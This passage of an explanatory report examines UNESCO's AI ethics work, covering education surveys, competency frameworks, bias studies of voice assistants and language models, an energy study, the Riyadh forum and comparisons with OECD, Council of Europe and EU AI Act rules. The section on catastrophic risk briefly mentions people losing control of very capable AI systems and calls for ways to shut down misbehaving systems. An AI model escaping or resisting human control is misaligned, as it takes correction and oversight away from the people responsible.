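Eleven is a minimum, since more than 140 governments did not answer the survey and some of them may have had lessons that UNESCO missed. The survey also counted documents, so it did not measure how many children had learned anything about AI. TAL Education Group, a Chinese tutoring company, helped fund the wider project.

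A second survey, in 2023, found that fewer than 10% of more than 450 schools and universities had policies or formal guidance on generative AI, according to The Silo's *Seven Steps For Countries To Regulate Generative AI In Education*. Only seven countries reported that they had developed or were developing AI training programmes for teachers. ChatGPT was about half a year old at the time of the survey, so the low share of institutions with policies or guidance was understandable.

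Later figures are higher. In a survey published in September 2025, UNESCO questioned 400 of its university chairs and networks in 90 countries. The UNESCO Courier's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 19% of their institutions had a formal AI policy and another 42% were developing guidance. The magazine's summary leads with the combined figure of nearly two thirds, though most of those institutions had not finished their guidance. Nine in ten respondents used AI tools in their work, yet more than half were unsure how useful the tools were for teaching or research. A quarter of institutions had encountered ethical problems, such as students relying too heavily on AI or disputes over who had written a publication.

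The two surveys' figures, under 10% and 19%, are not directly comparable. The first survey included schools, while the second covered only universities with a formal tie to UNESCO, which are probably more likely than most to follow its advice. Guidance has almost certainly spread since 2023, but the surveys can't be used to measure how fast.

### Who has adopted the frameworks

Miao counts more than 50 countries that are developing or completing national AI competency frameworks, up from seven. UNESCO has also trained more than 1,500 policy-makers from around 130 countries in regional seminars. Three countries appear by name as examples of adoption:

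- **Egypt** endorsed a national framework for teachers, prepared with UNESCO, in October 2025.
- **China** has frameworks for students and teachers in the province of Guangdong, published in March 2025. Beijing's city government issued guidelines for an AI curriculum that June.
- **Cambodia** has started work on a framework for teachers, with UNESCO's support and money from the Global Partnership for Education, an international fund.

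Egypt is the clearest case, because its government endorsed a specific document that UNESCO had helped to produce. China is a weaker case, because it was already among the 11 countries with an AI curriculum in 2022 and its national standards for computing lessons go back to 2004. Guangdong might well have written something similar without UNESCO. The total is hard to interpret, because "developing" can mean anything from a first meeting to a nearly finished text, and the count comes from the official who led the work.

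Organisations outside government have also used the frameworks. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Exploring how well Experience AI maps to UNESCO’s AI competency framework* compares UNESCO's curricular goals for students with the lesson objectives of Experience AI, a course the British education charity developed with Google DeepMind. The match was not one to one, but the comparison lets teachers see which of UNESCO's goals the lessons cover. Johns Hopkins University has built on the teacher framework for staff who train health professionals.

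*Bangladesh's AI Readiness* (Sultana, Samad and colleagues, 2026) drew on the frameworks for interviews with 25 computing students, nine lecturers and 25 people working in industry, and also examined 35 university programmes. It found almost no teaching on AI ethics, although Bangladesh's policy drafts cite the Recommendation. The interviewees came from a few leading departments and companies, so they don't represent the country. The gap may be wider elsewhere, since one would expect leading departments to offer such courses first. Zulkarin Jahangir, the critic of Bangladesh's readiness assessment, co-wrote the paper.

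### Does classroom technology help pupils learn?

UNESCO hosts an editorially independent team that produces the annual Global Education Monitoring Report. The 2023 edition, *Technology in education: A tool on whose terms?*, found little robust evidence that digital technology adds value in education. Products change about every three years on average, faster than researchers can evaluate them, and much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them. In the United Kingdom, only 7% of education technology companies had run randomised controlled trials. The report also found that having a phone nearby was enough to distract pupils from learning.

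Sweden has since become the most commonly cited warning about digital devices in schools. In The UNESCO Courier, the journalist Amélie Reichmuth reports that the country gave pupils their own laptops, but results did not improve, and mathematics results fell slightly among pupils from less educated families. Sweden now subsidises textbooks again. Reichmuth also points out that most Swedish teachers still use digital tools alongside other methods, so the country has adjusted its approach without abandoning the technology.

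Holmes, the co-author of the 2023 guidance, goes further in the same issue. Holmes dismisses several favourable reviews of ChatGPT's effect on learning as too poorly conducted to trust, and relies instead on a Turkish experiment with almost a thousand students. Students with access to ChatGPT did better than the others while they had it, but worse once the researchers took it away. Holmes concludes that the tool "inevitably undermines learning".

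The experiment, published as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), doesn't support "inevitably". It tested two versions of the chatbot. Students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower in the later exam than students without access. The other version gave hints written with teachers' help instead of full answers, and it largely removed the harm. The result is a good argument against giving pupils a general chatbot to use on their own, but it is also an argument for designing better tools, which Holmes leaves out.

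Holmes writes as a scholar, and UNESCO doesn't endorse every article in its magazine. UNESCO's own position in 2026 is milder. The editor-in-chief, Agnès Bardon, writes that schools have moved on from catching cheats to deciding what role AI should have, and that no machine can take over the whole of education. Miao is blunter in a slide presentation, calling AI "far from a sufficient maturity" and saying that promoting it without first building people's competence is "anti-educational". UNESCO still wants AI in schools, but only after someone has checked the tools and trained the teachers, and few ministries have the staff to check the tools.

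### From Siri to language models

UNESCO has also examined products that people use every day. Under the Recommendation's chapter on gender, states should keep stereotypes out of AI systems and help women take part in building them (Cupać 2025, *The Gender Code*). UNESCO supports these aims through Women4Ethical AI, a platform of women experts who advise governments and companies.

UNESCO published its best-known study of AI products, *I'd Blush If I Could*, with the EQUALS Skills Coalition in May 2019. The title is the answer that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, once gave to a user who called it a "bitch". The study argued that assistants with female voices, meek manners and a playful tolerance of abuse teach people to expect the same behavior from women.

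UNESCO did little testing of its own. For evidence of how voice assistants reply to harassment, it relied on a 2017 trial by the news site Quartz, whose reporter directed sexual insults and demands at Siri, Amazon's Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google's assistant. The assistants often deflected, joked or thanked the user. The trial was enough to show how the products behaved, but not whether such replies change the way people treat women.

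Apple had already replaced Siri's answer with "I don't know how to respond to that" by the time the study came out. In 2021 Apple stopped giving English-speaking users a female voice by default and asked them to choose one, and Amazon added a male voice for Alexa. Both changes were in line with UNESCO's advice. Neither company credited the study, and both had received many other complaints, so it probably added to the pressure on them but did not cause the changes by itself.

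The next study, *Challenging systematic prejudices* (2024), by UNESCO and the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence in Slovenia, tested the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and Llama 2 from Meta. The researchers measured which words the models linked to male and female names, gave them the beginnings of sentences to complete, and had them write stories.

Llama 2 placed women in domestic roles about four times as often as men. When a sentence began by mentioning a person's gender, roughly 20% of Llama 2's completions were sexist or misogynistic. For sentences about gay people, about 70% of Llama 2's completions and about 60% of GPT-2's were negative. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, showed less bias.

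These numbers come from old software, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was long out of ordinary use when the study appeared. Completing half a sentence is also an odd test, because it can lead a model to imitate the worst parts of the internet, while most people ask a chatbot a question. The 70% figure therefore doesn't establish how chatbots behave in 2026.

Research on newer models suggests that open sexism has become rarer but subtler bias remains. Bai and colleagues, in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), tested eight models that companies had trained to avoid prejudice and still found widespread stereotypes about gender, race, religion and health in their word associations and choices. Sorokovikova and colleagues, in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), found almost no difference when they set exam questions for models with male or female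 personas, but pronounced bias when they asked for advice on negotiating a salary.

A British study is closer to the decisions the Recommendation covers. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics swapped the genders in the case notes of 617 people receiving social care and had models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described men's health problems in more serious terms than women's, which could lead a council to give women less care. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Officials have to test the specific model they are offered, because models differ in their biases and a newer one may not be safe. All of these studies used models that companies have since replaced.

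### The energy study

Under the Recommendation's chapter on the environment, states should favour AI methods that use less energy and data. UNESCO and UCL tried to show how in *Smarter, Smaller, Stronger* (2025). Their researchers ran experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to compare ordinary use with several ways of saving energy.

Replacing a large general model with a small one built for a single task, such as translating or summarising, cut energy use by up to 90%. Shorter prompts and answers cut it by more than half in the tests. Compressing the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely, saved up to 44%.

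Each figure is a best case under its own conditions. A translation office that sends thousands of similar documents to a general chatbot could probably save a lot of energy by switching to a model that only translates, but a student with questions about history and chemistry couldn't use one. An eight-billion-parameter model is small by commercial standards, so the savings from compression or shorter prompts may differ for the largest systems.

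The report put the energy use of one chatbot prompt at 0.34 watt-hours and the yearly total at 310 gigawatt-hours, which implies about 2.5 billion prompts a day. The yearly total is as much electricity as three million people use in a low-income African country. It is less than 0.1 per cent of the 415 terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency estimated for all data centres in 2024, so shorter prompts would do little to reduce data centres' overall consumption.

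Companies have their own reasons to save electricity. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, down 33-fold in a year. Such gains are much larger than what users can achieve by being brief, but total demand can still rise if people use AI more, and an agent that works on a task for hours uses far more energy than a single short answer. UNESCO's advice is sound for an organisation choosing a model for a narrow job, but it does not limit how much AI anyone runs.

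## UNESCO's place among the bodies that govern AI

Any limit on how much AI people run would have to come from a body with more power than UNESCO. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe, the European Union and several other parts of the United Nations also work on AI. Of these, only the Council of Europe and the EU have written rules meant to be legally binding. UNESCO's advantage is that nearly every country is a member, and it tries to bring its members together at its Global Forum on the Ethics of AI.

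### From Prague to Riyadh

At the first forum, in Prague in December 2022, UNESCO launched its two assessment tools. At the second, in Kranj in February 2024, eight organisations signed the corporate commitment to the Recommendation. Arab News' *8 global tech firms commit to ethical AI in collaboration with UNESCO* (2024) lists Lenovo, Salesforce, Telefónica and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, among them. The third, in Bangkok in June 2025, included a research workshop, and UNESCO later published 36 abstracts from it, according to IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026). The Prague forum probably matters most of the three, because governments still use the tools launched there.

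The fourth forum took place in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026. UNESCO co-hosted it with the Saudi Data and AI Authority and the International Centre for AI Research and Ethics, and the stated purpose was to advance the Recommendation in all member states, according to DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

Before the Riyadh forum, Riyadh Daily's *Riyadh Hosts UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* announced participants from 194 countries. That is UNESCO's entire membership, so the figure seems to reflect who was invited rather than who came. About 60 ministers and international representatives took part, according to a report from Senegal's press agency carried by allAfrica, *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026). Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*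 (2026) reports that technology companies and researchers also attended.

The ministers met behind closed doors on 15 September and adopted a joint declaration, which makes these requests:

- Governments should keep building on the Recommendation.
- UNESCO should do more to help members write national AI strategies suited to their own circumstances, cultures and languages.
- Developing countries, especially in Africa, should have a larger part in governing AI and better access to the technology.
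- Governments, companies, universities and civil society should cooperate on problems that cross borders.

The passages of the declaration that allAfrica published contain no deadline, sum of money or binding commitment. The closest thing to an assigned task in them is work that UNESCO was already doing. The declaration is useful mainly as a sign that ministers still support the Recommendation five years on.

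At the opening ceremony, Abdullah Alghamdi, the head of the Saudi authority, called for common principles but wanted each country to fit its policies to its own priorities and culture. His position is looser than paragraph 65 of the Recommendation, which puts human rights first.

Saudi Arabia was an awkward host for a forum on AI ethics. When the UN held its Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh in December 2024, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch called for the release of people imprisoned for what they had written online. A Saudi court had sentenced one doctoral student, Salma al-Shehab, to 34 years in prison for her tweets, though later rulings reduced the sentence. The groups were writing about that earlier event, but their objection also applies to the AI ethics forum, since AI makes such posts easier to find.

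Khaled El-Enany, the former Egyptian antiquities minister who became UNESCO's Director-General in November 2025, said he valued the partnership with Saudi Arabia and welcomed the kingdom's efforts on ethical AI, according to Riyadh Daily's *UNESCO Director-General Values Partnership with Saudi Arabia*. There is a reasonable case for UNESCO going to Riyadh, because a standard for every country can't be discussed only in countries with good human rights records. The case would be stronger if UNESCO used such visits to press its hosts on surveillance and free expression.

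### Who does what at the United Nations

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, writes technical standards and runs the annual AI for Good summit in Geneva. Its work overlaps with UNESCO's, although in principle the ITU's engineers work out how systems should function and UNESCO deals with what people should use them for. Both agencies have frameworks for measuring a country's readiness for AI, and the UN Development Programme runs a third assessment. An understaffed ministry could end up answering similar questions for all three.

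The ITU and UNESCO jointly lead the inter-agency working group on AI, which the UN set up in 2020 to coordinate its agencies. In 2022 the heads of the UN's agencies endorsed ten principles for their own use of AI, which the group had based on the Recommendation. Under these principles, a UN agency that wants to use software to sort requests for aid, for example, should first show that the software is necessary and proportionate. This is one of the clearest cases of another institution adopting UNESCO's text, although the principles cover only the UN's own systems.

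In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a 39-member advisory body on AI. Its members came from government, business and research and served as individuals, so UNESCO had no seat as an organisation. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none.

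That is a good argument for UNESCO, whose members include nearly all of those 118. But the advisory body proposed new UN institutions, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who are to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year without telling governments what to do. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, and the panel published a preliminary report in July. Employees of the UN system, including UNESCO's staff, can't sit on the panel. UNESCO's staff could still supply it with evidence, most obviously from the country assessments.

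The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy, held its first meeting in Geneva that same month and is due to meet in New York in 2027. Its agenda includes human rights, help for developing countries, and the ethical, cultural and linguistic effects of AI. UNESCO has expertise in all of these, but its own Global Forum covers much of the same ground. The United States is about to leave UNESCO but will still belong to the UN, which gives the Dialogue an advantage.

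On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states in Geneva, adopted without a vote its first detailed resolution to deal only with the effects of AI on human rights. The legal scholar Yuval Shany summarises it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored the text, which has 23 operative paragraphs. In it the Council affirms that international law applies to AI, asks states to address harm to human rights when they regulate AI, and supports impact assessments for governments and companies.

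UNESCO's contribution is visible in the resolution's preamble, which cites the Recommendation alongside the main human rights treaties and the panel's preliminary report. The concerns about cultural diversity and languages with little digital data also appear in UNESCO's work. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. The resolution partly addresses Global Partners Digital's complaint about ethics displacing human rights law, because it uses the Recommendation, an ethical text, to support an argument about rights. But it creates no new treaty obligations, so a government that ignores the Recommendation could probably ignore the resolution too.

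### The Recommendation beside three other texts

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted principles on AI in 2019, two years before UNESCO did. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has written a treaty called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is separate from the European Union, which has passed a law, the AI Act.

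| Text | Who is covered | Does it bind? | Who enforces it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | all member states, with advice for companies | no | nobody; governments report on themselves | adopted in November 2021 |
| OECD principles | 47 adherents at the 2024 revision, including the EU | no | nobody; the OECD tracks national policies | revised in May 2024 |
| Council of Europe convention | countries that ratify it, including ones outside Europe | yes, for those countries | national oversight bodies; the parties review each other's reports | open for signature since September 2024; five ratifications bring it into force |
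| EU AI Act | organisations that sell or use AI in the EU, wherever they are based | yes | national authorities and the European Commission, with fines | applies in stages since February 2025 |

If the hypothetical welfare ministry's fraud software wrongly flagged a family in a country with only the Recommendation or the OECD principles, the family could quote the text but would need national law to force the ministry to act. If the country had ratified the convention and it was in force, the government would have to provide an accessible and effective remedy for human rights violations, though how the family used that remedy would still depend on national law.

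In the EU, the software would probably count as high-risk, because the AI Act covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. The supplier would have to test it and document how it works, and the ministry would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights and assign trained people to oversee it. These duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

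The AI Act and the Recommendation come closest in substance on social scoring, but only the Act spells out what it forbids. It bans scoring people on their behaviour or character if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

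The binding texts also have gaps. The convention excludes national defence and lets countries exempt national security, and the Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The convention also gives governments more freedom in how they apply it to private companies than to their own agencies. These exceptions somewhat support the view that a binding UNESCO text would have been narrower.

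UNESCO has the most members of the four bodies, and its Recommendation covers the widest range of subjects, with chapters on culture, gender and education. The EU and the Council of Europe both define an AI system, using versions of the OECD's definition, but UNESCO does not. Few governments need to choose among the four texts. France, for instance, is subject to the AI Act and has also endorsed the Recommendation and the OECD principles. The Recommendation matters more in a country that has little AI law and is not an OECD member.

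### Does it neglect catastrophic risk?

Some of the best-known AI researchers worry most about dangers that UNESCO's members hardly discussed when they negotiated the Recommendation. They fear that people could lose control of very capable systems, or that such systems could help someone make a weapon that kills millions. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. The statement put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war.

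The Recommendation looks thin by the signatories' standard, though they weren't writing about UNESCO. Its principle on safety and security, paragraph 27, is two sentences long. The first calls for preventing unwanted harms and vulnerabilities to attack, and the second recommends good data for training and checking models.

That paragraph does not represent the whole text. The chapter on governance calls for international standards with measurable, testable levels of safety, and for continued research into AI's safety and security risks. The rules on human control over irreversible and life-and-death decisions are also relevant. But these provisions would be little help to a company deciding whether a new model was too dangerous to release, because UNESCO's members left the actual standards for others to write. The preamble also says that dealing with risks should not hamper innovation, a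 position that anyone who wants a pause in the development of advanced AI would reject.

Later texts go further. The OECD's 2024 revision calls for ways to override, repair or safely shut down systems that behave in undesired ways. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice that helps them comply lists loss of control and help with biological or chemical weapons among these risks.

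Paragraph 1 of UNESCO's Recommendation confines it to ethical issues "within UNESCO's mandate", which covers education, science, culture and communication. This mandate is a good reason to leave weapons to other bodies, but a weaker reason to say little about losing control of AI, which is a scientific question as well as a military one.

The other defence is that present harms deserve priority. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, made this case in March 2023. Responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, they argued that focusing on hypothetical dangers distracts from the harm companies already do, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power in a few hands. Their concerns are much closer than Hinton's to what the Recommendation's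 chapters cover.

The disagreement is partly about how likely the harms are and partly about whether attention to one kind takes attention away from the other. The trade-off seems real but small for UNESCO. Staff who help a ministry check its welfare software couldn't easily test frontier models instead, but they could add questions about severe accidents to the readiness assessment.

El-Enany has begun to talk more like those who are more worried about AI. In an interview with Agence France-Presse, published in Noovo Info's *L’UNESCO peut être un «modérateur» dans le «débat global» sur l’IA* (2026), he warned that AI could get out of control if nobody intervenes. The article links the growing debate to a series of incidents and to alarmed statements from researchers and executives. The Recommendation's wording has not changed since 2021.

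### The United States leaves again

The United States helped found UNESCO in 1945, left at the end of 1984 and returned in 2003. In 2011 it stopped paying its dues because UNESCO had admitted Palestine as a member. UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its budget and had to cut staff and programmes. The United States left again at the end of 2018 and came back in July 2023.

In July 2025 the Trump administration announced a third US departure from UNESCO, to take effect on 31 December 2026. It accused UNESCO of bias against Israel and of promoting divisive social and cultural causes, and it objected to the focus on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and, again, to Palestine's membership. AI was not among the main reasons. Azoulay, then Director-General, replied that the accusations contradicted UNESCO's actual work, especially its teaching about the Holocaust. Nicaragua is leaving on the same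 day, after a dispute over a press freedom prize.

Azoulay put the American share of UNESCO's total budget at 8% and said that no layoffs were planned. The American share of the UN's regular budget is higher, at 22% in 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?*. UNESCO has raised more voluntary money from other donors since 2018, so losing American funding should hurt it less than it did in 2011.

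The effect of the US withdrawal on UNESCO's AI work can still mostly only be predicted, since the United States remains a member until the end of December. The readiness assessments are probably fairly safe, because their main donors' funding does not depend on US membership. Staff who depend on the regular budget are more at risk.

When the Biden administration rejoined UNESCO in 2023, its officials argued that American absence had let China gain influence over the organization's standards for AI and technology education. The evidence only partly supports this. China hosted the 2019 conference that produced the Beijing Consensus, but UNESCO's members kept the Recommendation's strongest language on human rights even though the United States had no vote in the negotiations.

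American companies can stay involved with UNESCO whatever their government does, and the EU's AI Act will still apply to those that sell in Europe. But the US departure weakens UNESCO's claim to speak for the whole world on AI, because the government with the most influence over the leading developers will have no vote.

### What El-Enany wants

El-Enany wants UNESCO to be the "moderator" of the global debate on AI. He told Agence France-Presse that AI and science had taken up more of his speeches, trips and conferences in his first ten months than any other subject. He thinks UNESCO is well placed for the role because it talks to governments, universities and the largest AI companies, and it now works on AI with more than 80 governments. He invited Pope Leo XIV, whom he described as an indispensable partner, to speak at the Paris headquarters on 25 September. The Pope had called in May for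 the world to "disarm" AI.

El-Enany makes two points that go beyond general support for cooperation. In Qatar News Agency's *UNESCO Chief Says AI Governance Requires Combined Global Efforts* (2026), he says that ethics means making AI serve people and sustainable development as well as preventing damage. He also told Noovo Info that every country wants AI but not all of them take part in making it. Poorer members are likely to care more about this unequal participation than about the details of paragraph 26.

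Moderating is a realistic aim for UNESCO, which cannot enforce its own text. But the Global Dialogue is a serious rival in that role, because all UN members can attend it and it can draw on the Scientific Panel's reports. UNESCO has a stronger claim to a role through its work inside ministries and schools, where the Dialogue has no staff. El-Enany seems to recognise this, as he told the agency that UNESCO must not stop at texts.
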